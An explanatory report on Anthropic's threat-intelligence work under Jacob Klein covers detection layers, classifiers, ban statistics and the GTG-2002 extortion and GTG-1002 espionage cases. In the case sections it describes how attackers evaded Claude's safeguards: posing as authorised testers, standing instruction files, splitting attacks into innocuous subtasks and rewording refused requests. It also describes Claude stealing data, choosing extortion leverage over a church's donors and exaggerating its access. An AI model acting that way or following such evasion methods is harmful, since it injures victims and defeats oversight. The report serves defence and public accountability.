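# Jacob Klein on how Anthropic counters misuse of Claude

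## Klein's job and how Anthropic finds and stops misuse

Jacob Klein is the head of Threat Intelligence at Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Threat intelligence is the work of finding out who is attacking, how and why, so that others can defend themselves. Most people in the field study attacks on their employer or its customers, but Klein's team mostly studies people who use Claude against others. The security industry calls them threat actors, a term for any person or group that uses a system to do deliberate harm, from a lone scammer to a state hacking unit.

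These people can reach Claude through a chat website, a programming interface that connects it to other software, or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude Code is an agent, meaning it can carry out a series of actions, such as writing programs and running them on the user's machine. It can therefore do parts of a crime that a chatbot could only explain.

Before joining Anthropic, Klein built up the Trust and Safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to the speaker profile *Jacob Klein* from the RSA Conference, a security industry event. Klein had earlier been a strategic threat intelligence manager at Google and designed its approach to countering violent extremism. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, adds in its own profile that the Google job spanned the 2020 US election and the COVID-19 pandemic. According to both profiles, the Anthropic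 team also red-teams the company's safeguards, meaning that it attacks them to find the gaps.

Klein's views are on record mostly as spoken remarks. Discussing an extortion case in August 2025, Klein told The Verge that one person with AI agents can now do what once took a team. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* excerpts the remark. Technology Magazine (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Klein about an espionage campaign. At a SANS summit near Washington in April 2026, covered in SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats* (2026), Klein said, "My job is to find bad actors and understand what they're doing." In an Anthropic video from August 2025, *Threat Intelligence: How Anthropic stops AI cybercrime*, Klein and the investigator Alex Moix answer a colleague's questions. Klein also wrote a June 2026 study with two co-authors.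 Anthropic's threat reports present the company's views, so their claims can be attributed to Klein only where Klein repeats them.

In the video, Klein describes the team as "responsible for finding and deeply understanding sophisticated cases of misuse". Klein says such cases are very rare. When the team finds one, it works with the rest of the company to make that kind of abuse harder to repeat.

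### From detection to sharing

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the work into six steps. The team detects misuse through automated tools, Anthropic's enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. It then investigates what the user was doing and how, and attributes the activity to a particular person or group where the evidence allows. It bans the accounts involved and uses the findings to improve Anthropic's detection systems, policies and products. Finally, it shares what it has learned with governments, other threat intelligence teams and the public when relevant.

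Detection often starts with something unusual. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes comparing signs of abuse, such as a sudden spike in an account's activity, with how accounts normally behave. Staff also check outside reports against Anthropic's own records and watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. In one case from the video, the team found advertisements for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) on underground forums and traced them to the Claude user who had built it.

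Anthropic's investigators see what happens on the company's platform much better than what happens off it. Its March 2025 threat report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*, describes four cases. In three of them, which involved security cameras, fake recruiters and a novice's malware, Anthropic banned the accounts even though it could not confirm that the scheme had succeeded or that anyone had used the tools.

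Attribution is harder, and AI has probably made it harder still. Investigators used to treat skill as a clue to who was responsible, since only a few well-funded groups could run a complex operation. Anthropic warns in its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, that this clue is no longer reliable, because AI gives individuals the same skills. The company assigns each actor it tracks a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number, which lets it follow the actor without claiming to know a name. Sometimes it goes further, as when it judged that GTG-20006's activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The fourth case in the March 2025 report was a business that ran political bot accounts for clients. Anthropic thought the content looked like the work of state-backed campaigns but could not confirm the link.

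The steps overlap in practice. During the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them over ten days, while it was still mapping the operation. A ban stops only activity that runs on Claude. Klein told Axios in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that some actors had switched to open-source models, which they can run themselves, once Anthropic's safeguards or bans hindered them too much.

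*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) shows how findings about banned users improve detection. Guru, Moix and Klein studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' techniques. They then scored each account from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the actor (including intent and skill), up to 35 for how far the model and its interface could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm.

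The signs that security teams usually rely on were weak indicators of how dangerous an actor was. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), as did the number of techniques an actor used with the full score (r = 0.27). The choice of tool didn't separate the dangerous accounts from the others either, since 80% of the actors had misused Claude Code. The best marker was lateral movement, or spreading from one breached machine to others in the same network. Only 54 of the 832 actors used Claude for it, and they averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Anthropic has since adjusted its automated detection to look for the techniques associated with high scores.

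The study is more useful for ranking the accounts Anthropic catches than for estimating how many it misses, because every account in it had already been caught. Anthropic's own detection systems also supplied part of the score. The share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret the rise mainly as a change in what attackers do, but say better detection may have contributed.

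Klein and Moix say in the video that, besides publishing case studies, Anthropic has agreements with a number of companies and governments and passes them specific indicators. An indicator is a technical trace of an attacker that others can search for, such as an IP address, an email address or a file signature. A company that finds the same email address among its own customers can remove that account too.

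### Layers of defence

The Threat Intelligence team handles misuse that gets past Anthropic's other defences, which Klein and Moix describe in the video as a series of layers.

The innermost layer is the model's training. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, using human feedback and a written set of principles it calls a constitution. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the aim is for Claude to recognise a harmful request even when the user disguises it with clever framing or role-play.

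Anthropic monitors Claude's conversations with classifiers, which are automated systems that read requests or answers and flag or block those that look harmful. These classifiers are versions of Claude, each set to detect a particular kind of violation, and several can run at once during a conversation. If a classifier flags a likely attempt to produce malware, it can trigger extra instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply.

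A further layer, called offline rules in the video, checks the text of prompts for signs of malice separately from the live conversation. Another checks new accounts for suspicious features at sign-up. Anthropic was adding to this layer in April 2026 by starting to ask some users to prove their identity, according to a copy of its help page on Diffchecker. The outermost layer is information from governments and other technology companies, which may already know that a person or organisation is malicious.

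Klein and Moix say in the video that Anthropic does not expect any of these layers to be perfect. One reason is jailbreaks, which use wording or context to get a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. The extortionist of 2025 used role-play, which Claude's training is supposed to help it recognise, and posed as a security tester with permission to break into the target systems. Both the trained refusals and the later defences failed.

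That disguise works because cybersecurity is a dual-use field, where the same knowledge can be used for harm or protection. Security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses, so their prompts can look much like a criminal's. A classifier strict enough to stop every attacker would block many defenders. Anthropic's classifiers also have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) without using too much computing power or interrupting too many harmless conversations.

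Some misuse looks much like ordinary use. The video describes North Koreans who use Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at Western companies under false identities, to earn money for their sanctioned government. They asked for help with coding tasks, but also asked what a muffin was and how it differed from a cupcake. Only about 10% of the activity looked suspicious, mainly fake résumés and help with interview questions, and a filter that reads one message at a time could not have caught the rest. Anthropic also found these users by the network infrastructure they connected through, which investigators in government and industry were already tracking. The layers of detection made up for each other's weaknesses, but only because those investigators had already done much of the work.

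### Finding patterns across many conversations

Anthropic reads conversations in bulk to find misuse that looks harmless message by message. In its March 2025 report, the company calls its intelligence programme a "safety net" for harms that standard detection misses, and names two techniques its investigators used alongside classifiers.

One is Clio, a tool that groups conversations into broad topics so that staff can see what people use Claude for without reading individual chats. The other is hierarchical summarisation, in which a system writes a short summary of each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for concerns about the account as a whole. People can then review a page of summaries instead of thousands of exchanges, which would be too many to read.

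The political bot business in the March 2025 report is an example of the misuse this method can catch. Its operator ran more than 100 accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook and had Claude decide, post by post, whether each invented persona should like, share, comment or do nothing. Each decision would look trivial on its own, but together they formed a covert campaign that engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. The March report does not separate what the summaries contributed from what the classifiers did, so the case doesn't show how much the summaries helped.

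### How many accounts Anthropic bans

Anthropic publishes its account ban totals every six months on a website called the Transparency Hub. The reported total fell from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). It then rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

These totals count accounts rather than attackers, and one person may hold many accounts. The two 2026 editions list breaches of Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms among the grounds for enforcement, along with its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use Claude. The totals can therefore include a student who gets homework help from Claude in an unsupported country as well as an extortionist. Anthropic does not break the totals down by reason. The August 2025 edition mentioned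 only the Usage Policy, Anthropic's rules on what people may do with Claude, so the basis of the count may have widened after that. But the wording did not change between the two 2026 editions, so it cannot explain the almost eightfold jump between them.

The 832 accounts in the 2026 study are closer to what most people would call attackers, but they are not a full count either. Guru and colleagues chose them from a larger set of banned cyber accounts because their records were detailed enough to analyse.

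Banned users can appeal, and the results give some idea of how often Anthropic gets it wrong.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

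Until the end of 2025, Anthropic upheld nearly every ban that a user challenged. In the first half of 2026, it reversed more than one in ten of the bans that users challenged. Total bans grew almost eightfold from the previous half-year, while reversals grew about 25-fold, from roughly 1.2 to 3.7 per thousand bans. Most likely, the increase in bans affected more people who had done nothing wrong, though a more generous appeals process would produce the same figures.

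The number of wrongful bans is probably higher than 42,000, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed and some of those who didn't will also have been wrongly banned. If both groups were wrongly banned at the same rate, the total would be around 1.2 million. That is almost certainly too high, since wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal than someone who has lost one of many fake accounts.

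## The 2025 extortion case and what bans and new classifiers achieve

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that one person, whom it labelled GTG-2002, had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and had then demanded money to keep it private. The victims included a defence contractor, a financial institution, several healthcare providers and a church. In the ransom notes, the operator demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and in a few cases more, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

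Klein said the operator appeared to be an individual hacker outside the United States, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbot's Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers*. It is unclear how many victims paid. Anthropic counted the 17 victims within a single month, while Gizmodo reports that the whole operation lasted more than three months.

The operator first wrote a file of instructions for Claude Code to follow in every session. It contained the false story about authorised security testing, a list of preferred methods and guidance on which targets to prioritise. Claude Code then scanned thousands of the gateways that staff use to reach company networks from outside, helped break into vulnerable ones, collected passwords and copied files.

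Ransomware gangs usually lock a victim's files, but this operator threatened to publish them. Claude read the stolen records to work out what each victim would most want to hide and how much it could afford, then drafted the ransom note. Klein and Moix explain in the August 2025 video that Claude found the church's donor records and concluded that the operator could make the church pay by threatening to expose who had given money and how much.

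Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". This slightly overstates Claude's role, because the operator chose the methods, wrote the instructions and kept prompting it, though Claude did decide how to get into networks and which data to take. Klein also described the attack as something a sophisticated actor could now do alone, so it is weak evidence that AI turns beginners into capable attackers. A better example from the same report is a UK-based ransomware seller who, in Anthropic's judgement, could not have written working encryption without Claude.

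### Anthropic's response

Anthropic banned the operator's accounts. It then began developing a classifier for this specific kind of activity and added a second detection method, so that its standard enforcement system would pick up similar behaviour. It also sent technical indicators to partners. In a summary published with the report, Anthropic (2025) described the classifier as already developed, so it is unclear whether the classifier was in use when the report was published.

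The second detection method filled a gap. Anthropic's investigators had found GTG-2002 through what the company calls ad hoc threat hunting, which suggests that its routine checks had not flagged the accounts. They found a Chinese actor the same way. That actor had used Claude throughout a nine-month campaign and appears to have broken into major Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases.

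Klein confirmed to The Verge that Anthropic had responded to every case in the report in much the same way, by banning the accounts, building new classifiers or other detection, and sharing information with the appropriate government agencies. The report itself lists no response for several of the shorter cases, including a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that helped romance scammers write to their victims. The bot offered models from several companies, so its users could still have used the others if only Anthropic had banned it.

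Bans also tend to come after some of the damage. The ransomware seller had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January 2025, at $400 to $1,200 a package, and banning the seller could not undo sales already made. In another case, a Russian-speaking developer used Claude to write malware, and within two hours samples appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people check suspicious files. Klein and Moix argue in the video that attacks now move too fast for a person to review each alert.

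After the extortion case, Klein said that Anthropic had robust safeguards but that "determined actors sometimes attempt to evade our systems through sophisticated techniques", as Gizmodo reported. This operator succeeded in evading them and reached at least 17 organisations. The August 2025 documents came out too early to show whether the new classifier would have stopped a similar attack, and Anthropic's September 2026 report does not address this.

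### Why shared indicators matter

The North Korean job fraud, in which most requests looked like ordinary programming, shows how much Anthropic can depend on information from outside. Anthropic sorted these users' activity into four categories:

| Use of Claude | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Building the visible parts of websites and apps | 61% |
| General programming and scripting | 26% |
| Preparing for job interviews | 10% |
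| Building server systems | 3% |

About 80% of the use was consistent with someone who already had a job and was trying to keep it. Klein told The Verge that for these schemes, North Korea typically picks people who have been to college, have IT experience or can communicate in English. The users Anthropic found often lacked those skills and asked Claude to do almost everything.

Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting on the scheme, then found more through private exchanges with partners. After banning them, it improved the tools it uses to collect known indicators and match them against activity on its platform.

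Automated checks did better against Contagious Interview, another North Korean campaign, which sends software developers fake job offers and coding tests that contain malware. On 22 October 2024, its operators created four Claude accounts. Anthropic's systems banned two immediately, before either had sent a prompt, and the operators abandoned the other two without using them.

Other companies probably also contributed to that success. The group connected through internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported, though Anthropic does not say exactly what triggered the bans. The group continued its campaign after losing Claude and developed new malware. Outside researchers have counted more than 140 victims worldwide.

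### What 832 banned accounts added

Anthropic can learn from individual cases only about the attackers its investigators happen to find. To look for wider patterns, the study of 832 banned accounts matched 13,873 observed actions to 482 attack techniques.

Guru and colleagues designed their 0-to-100 risk score to detect danger before an attack happens. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead, so someone who has built working malware but not yet harmed anyone could still score up to 70. The drawback is that a high score does not mean an attack is likely to succeed.

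Most of the actors used Claude to prepare attacks, and 560 of the 832 used it to write malware. Over the year, though, their use shifted towards work inside networks they had already entered. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose 8.9% between the two halves of the study, while its use for phishing (tricking people into giving up access) fell 8.6%. Guru and colleagues think this shift partly explains why more of the actors scored medium risk or above in the second half.

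Besides updating its classifiers to look for high-scoring techniques, Anthropic is developing ways to detect an AI agent that carries out many steps of an attack without human help. Counting the techniques an actor uses would not be enough to detect this, because dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many as GTG-1002, the espionage operation of late 2025 that scored the maximum of 100.

Anthropic also now blocks certain requests to its most capable models as they arrive, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. Security professionals can still get help with higher-risk dual-use work through a verification programme. If these blocks had existed in 2025, they might have stopped parts of the extortion operation while it was under way.

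Guru and colleagues needed detailed records, so their sample may over-represent heavy users. They also studied only one company's models, so the results may not hold for people who use other systems. A selected sample of people whom Anthropic caught is not enough to show that the number of AI-enabled attackers is growing.

Claude graded each actor's technical skill, but those grades seem to have little effect on the ranking. When Guru and colleagues left them out, the ranking of all 832 actors barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96) and the top six stayed in the same order. A harder problem is that the scoring gives particular weight to activities such as lateral movement, so some of the link between those activities and high scores may come from the scoring method.

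Guru and colleagues accept that better detection partly explains the rise in risk. Better detection could also have produced the apparent shift towards work inside networks, so the shift is not firm evidence that attackers changed.

### What happened after the bans

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives better evidence of how well bans work, because for some cases it records how far the operation had progressed or what the actor did next. Bans worked best against unfinished projects that still needed Claude.

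In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial surveillance platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. Claude analysed posts in batches of about 25 and estimated each author's location, demographic group and political leanings. The platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real targets.

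This is close to the best result a ban can achieve, but the ban may only have delayed the work. The journalism network Forbidden Stories described a similar S2T product in February 2023, so the vendor probably did not need Claude to build one.

A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to do most of the engineering for a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. The platform can write a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant requirement for this removed. The authorities run the platform on their own machines with other models. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's design work with Claude, but the company acknowledges that the ban did not affect the finished platform.

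Axios presents Mali as an example of an operation that continued elsewhere after losing Claude. Anthropic's account differs slightly, suggesting that Claude helped build the system but wasn't needed to run it. By then, even banning the consultant from every commercial model would have made no difference.

Chinese and Iranian security bodies used Claude for more of their daily work. One Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit once had many teams of analysts, but by 2026 it was a single office producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Klein told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. "They're effectively automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus," he said.

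A ban interrupts this kind of work, but Claude had often helped for some time before Anthropic acted. In one Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest. The user then reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. In another, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard stopped it.

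Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked Iranian units, one of which claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. Claude had refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but had helped with many of the software tools they needed for surveillance. In a separate Iranian malware case, Claude likewise refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks. Anthropic says it is using such cases to improve its detection and Claude's training.

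Stolen access makes bans even harder. Businesses connect their software to Claude with an API key, a secret code that works like a password. In 2026, criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole API keys from companies they had broken into. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A politically motivated hacker, working alone, ran a month-long hacking campaign using only stolen keys.

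When an attacker uses a stolen key, the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer, who pays for it. Anthropic cannot rely on suspicious sign-up details, because the account is genuine. Cutting off the key stops the attacker only until they steal another, and may also interrupt the victim's business. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers and did not breach Anthropic's own systems.

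Other actors use more accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news, and Anthropic expects that person to try to return. A much larger example is the Chinese company Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of using Claude's answers to train its own models without permission. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A ban mostly adds to the costs of an organisation with that many accounts in reserve.

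Stronger safeguards can also push people towards models with weaker ones. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities, then gave up when Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees turned to an older Claude model and a rival American company's model because they thought the protections were weaker. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes a separate case in which a platform sent a rival model a biology request that Claude had refused.

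These cases support Klein's remark to Axios about actors who move to open-source models. Klein gave no figures, so it is hard to say how many banned users give up, how many return under another name and how many continue elsewhere with a less capable model.

Sharing information can help when an actor moves between companies. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who kept returning to its platform, and Anthropic then found an operator using Claude to write fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Anthropic removed the account and built detection for that pattern of behaviour. This is much less useful against someone who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because no AI company can see the activity or close the account.

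## The 2025 espionage case and the dispute over what to publish

Guru and colleagues gave their maximum risk score to GTG-1002, an espionage group that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed on 13 November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was Chinese state-sponsored and used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

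The hackers seem to have failed to breach most of their targets. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported as many as four. Some coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opens by reporting that the group breached at least 30 organisations. Anthropic told the Journal that the hackers had not broken into any part of the US government, but would not comment on whether they had tried.

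### How the operation worked

The group built a framework, software that takes a model through many steps in sequence. A person entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude to do in parallel. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, much as the extortionist GTG-2002 had done.

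Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. It did most of this with standard security tools that anyone can download. The human operators decided when to start breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper, and which data to take. Anthropic wrote in its shorter public summary that there were perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on it.

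Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but it did not publish its calculation. Because the estimate was based on activity on Claude, it probably leaves out much of the labour of building the framework. At peak activity, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second. The summary first gave the rate as thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.

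Claude was also unreliable. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The role-play got the group past Claude's training for a while, but the attack went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners. It also improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. It was still developing this kind of detection when the study of banned accounts came out in June 2026.

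The notifications probably mattered more than the bans for organisations that the group had already entered. The attackers had created backdoors, and Anthropic found signs that they had passed their access to other teams, which could have continued without Claude.

### Who was behind it

Anthropic is highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said Anthropic had further evidence it could not reveal.

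China rejects the accusation. A spokesman for its embassy in Washington told the Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex, and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" China. Several analysts pointed out in The Express Tribune that Anthropic has not released the technical evidence outsiders would need to settle the matter.

Klein's evidence varies in strength. Office hours are easy to fake and fit anyone with a desk job in the right time zone. According to *Synthetic APTs* (2026), a paper on identifying hacking groups by their techniques, attackers who use the same AI agents may start to leave similar traces, so similar behaviour is becoming a weaker clue. This is a particular problem with GTG-1002, which relied on common tools. Shared infrastructure would be better evidence, but Anthropic kept the details private.

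Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own. "So they did want to be seen," Saade told CyberScoop, suggesting the attack might have been a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, sees the group's choice of Claude over Chinese models such as DeepSeek as a sign of Anthropic's lead. Chinese security bodies later used Claude for routine surveillance too, with no obvious wish for publicity.

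### Klein's accounts of how autonomous it was

Klein described the operation to at least three news outlets, and the quotes can sound contradictory. Klein told the Journal that the hackers could start an attack "literally with the click of a button" and had little to do after that. People stepped in only at a few points, to tell Claude to continue, stop or check something that looked wrong.

Klein also mentioned the button to CyberScoop, but he put more emphasis on the human work that came before it: "The hardest part of this entire system was building this framework." People also reviewed each stage. After Claude had listed a target's systems, for example, someone looked at the list before Claude started testing them. Klein said this human involvement was why Anthropic had not called the operation fully automatic. He thought the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

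The two accounts are consistent, since the Journal quote is about launching an attack with a finished system, while the CyberScoop interview also covers building it. They also roughly agree on the number of human checks, as CyberScoop counted at least four in Anthropic's diagram of the attack. The checks took little time, but the attack depended on them because, as Klein told the Journal, Claude "would exaggerate its access and capabilities".

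At the SANS summit in April 2026, Klein said, "Once it was built, it was fairly easy," and added that the human had become the supervisor, SiliconANGLE reported.

Klein's remarks to VentureBeat are harder to reconcile with the others. He said that "what required specialized skills now requires basic prompting knowledge" and that any mid-sized criminal group had the resources to achieve what the hackers did. This is plausible for a group with good programmers, but basic prompting knowledge probably wouldn't be enough if building the framework was the hardest part. The prompting claim also fits poorly with Anthropic's description of GTG-1002 as well-resourced and professionally coordinated.

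Basic prompting might be enough for someone who gets a finished framework from somebody else. Klein may have meant this, but VentureBeat gives too little context to tell. Readers should also treat its article with some caution because it attributes to Anthropic's report a comparison to "10-15 skilled operators" that the report does not contain.

The claim about prompting had become more accurate by September 2026, when Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of actor it investigated, and that anyone could download frameworks that did much the same job. But some skill still seems to matter. In the study of banned accounts it published that June, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, meaning the ability to organise AI agents into a working operation, now separated high-risk actors from low-risk ones.

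### Why Anthropic publishes its cases

Anthropic said it disclosed GTG-1002 to help people in industry, government and research strengthen their defences. Anthropic (2025) had given the same reason for publishing the extortion case that August. In September 2026 it added that it had a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services and hoped other AI developers would recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. At the SANS summit, Klein promised that Anthropic would be transparent and hoped other labs would offer "the same level of visibility".

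The GTG-1002 report is probably more useful to other AI developers than to the people who defend company networks. "Only in aggregate did the attack pattern emerge," Klein told VentureBeat. Another AI company can act on that by checking whether a customer's harmless-looking requests add up to an attack. A hospital's security staff cannot see the attacker's prompts, so they mostly learn from the report that an intruder may now move faster than a person could.

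Outside information can help Anthropic. In 2026, a tip from the investigative group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner led the company to an account that produced pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic. The group's reporting also independently confirmed who was involved, a check that the attribution of GTG-1002 lacks. It is harder to show that Anthropic's published reports have helped another AI company catch someone.

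Publishing also has commercial benefits. Jones argues that such disclosures work as marketing because they make Claude look powerful and Anthropic look responsible. *Anthropic Claude Code automating APT hacks, KnownSec leak* (2025), an episode of the security podcast Three Buddy Problem, described the announcement as "conflicting self-promotion". A commercial motive is a good reason to want evidence that outsiders can check, though it doesn't make the report wrong.

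Deterrence would be another reason to publish, since people who expect exposure may decide not to try. But Klein does not mention it in these interviews or in the reported remarks at SANS, and it is not among the reasons Anthropic gave in August 2025, November 2025 or September 2026. The closest Klein comes is saying in the August 2025 video that the team works to make each type of abuse "much harder to recreate", which means blocking attackers rather than deterring them. The idea that publication deters attackers is therefore an inference about Anthropic's reports and should not be attributed to Klein or the company.

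Anthropic could test the idea by comparing how often actors it exposed publicly returned with how often similar actors it banned quietly did. It would also need data from other AI companies, because someone who stops using Claude may have switched to another model. Messages in which criminals say they avoid Claude for fear of exposure would also be useful evidence. A drop in attacks after a report would not be enough to show that exposure deters misuse, since bans and better classifiers could have caused it.

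The little evidence available doesn't suggest that exposure deters attackers. The North Korean group behind Contagious Interview kept operating after Google and Silent Push reported its infrastructure. Government hackers may have little to fear from exposure by a foreign company, and if Saade is right about GTG-1002, that group wanted publicity. GTG-1002's methods also became more common in the year after Anthropic described them, but better models and free frameworks could explain the spread, so the report didn't necessarily encourage anyone.

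### The dispute over indicators

The day after the disclosure, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote, as CyberScoop reported.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for coming forward but wanted much more detail. Easterly asked which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, where Claude had made things up, how often people had to intervene, and how reliable the results were. Easterly argued that defenders would find it harder to learn from the case without seeing prompts, code samples and failures.

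Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with whom it has information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to share them with the general public.

This answers part of Beaumont's complaint, because some defenders did get indicators. An organisation with no agreement, though, could benefit only indirectly, for example through a security supplier that had one. Klein gives no reason for the secrecy in his published remarks, but an obvious one is that attackers also read public reports and can abandon an address as soon as they see it there. Private sharing doesn't help journalists and independent researchers who want to check Anthropic's account.

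Klein's reply does not address Easterly's questions, because IP addresses don't show how often Claude failed. Anthropic had answered some of her questions in the report by describing the human decision points and Claude's false claims, but it gave no error rates. Withholding the prompts is defensible because they could teach others how to get past Claude's safeguards, but error rates would be much safer to publish.

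Anthropic largely agrees with Beaumont that the techniques were ordinary. It wrote in September 2026 that none of the hacking operations in its new report depended on a technique defenders had never seen. It thinks the danger is that AI lets attackers use familiar techniques faster, on more targets and with fewer people. If so, defenders need to respond in time as well as detect each technique.

The September 2026 report also printed indicators for several cases:

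| Case | Actor | Indicators in the report |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage group | A list of indicators |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | IP addresses, Telegram group IDs and places where they sent stolen data |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies | IP addresses |
| GTG-50021 | Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold fake Claude access | A list of indicators |
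| GTG-50029 | Lone French-speaking political hacker | IP addresses, domains and online services |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking espionage group | None |

Anthropic does not explain why it started publishing indicators or why it left out GTG-10007. For some new cases, publishing indicators meets Beaumont's main demand. It does not help anyone check the attribution of GTG-1002, because the report covers only activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards.

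The indicators may also go out of date quickly. GTG-20006 used AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected its malware and, when one had, to rewrite the malware until it was no longer detected. A published file signature is of little use against a group that can do this, although the group's IP addresses and domains may remain useful for longer.

For that reason, the details Easterly wanted may be worth more to defenders in the long run than a list of addresses. Anthropic supplied some of those details in September 2026. It described how several groups divided work between agents and which decisions people still made themselves, and it listed the reusable instructions that attackers had written for their agents. But its accounts of the hacking cases still lack figures for how often Claude got things wrong.

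### Private intelligence work

Basu wrote in September 2026 that leading AI companies were "becoming unlikely intelligence agencies in their own right". Anthropic had just reported on a Yemeni team that used Claude Code to develop missile guidance software, an Iran-linked operation that helped target US naval forces, and Russian drones designed to select human targets without human approval. State agencies would normally discover such projects, but Anthropic could see them because the people involved had asked Claude for help.

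Anthropic can also see some projects unusually early. It may find an influence campaign while someone is still choosing targets and writing the material, whereas social media companies usually notice one once its posts are circulating. After the content leaves Claude, Anthropic loses sight of the campaign and has to rely on public research and other companies.

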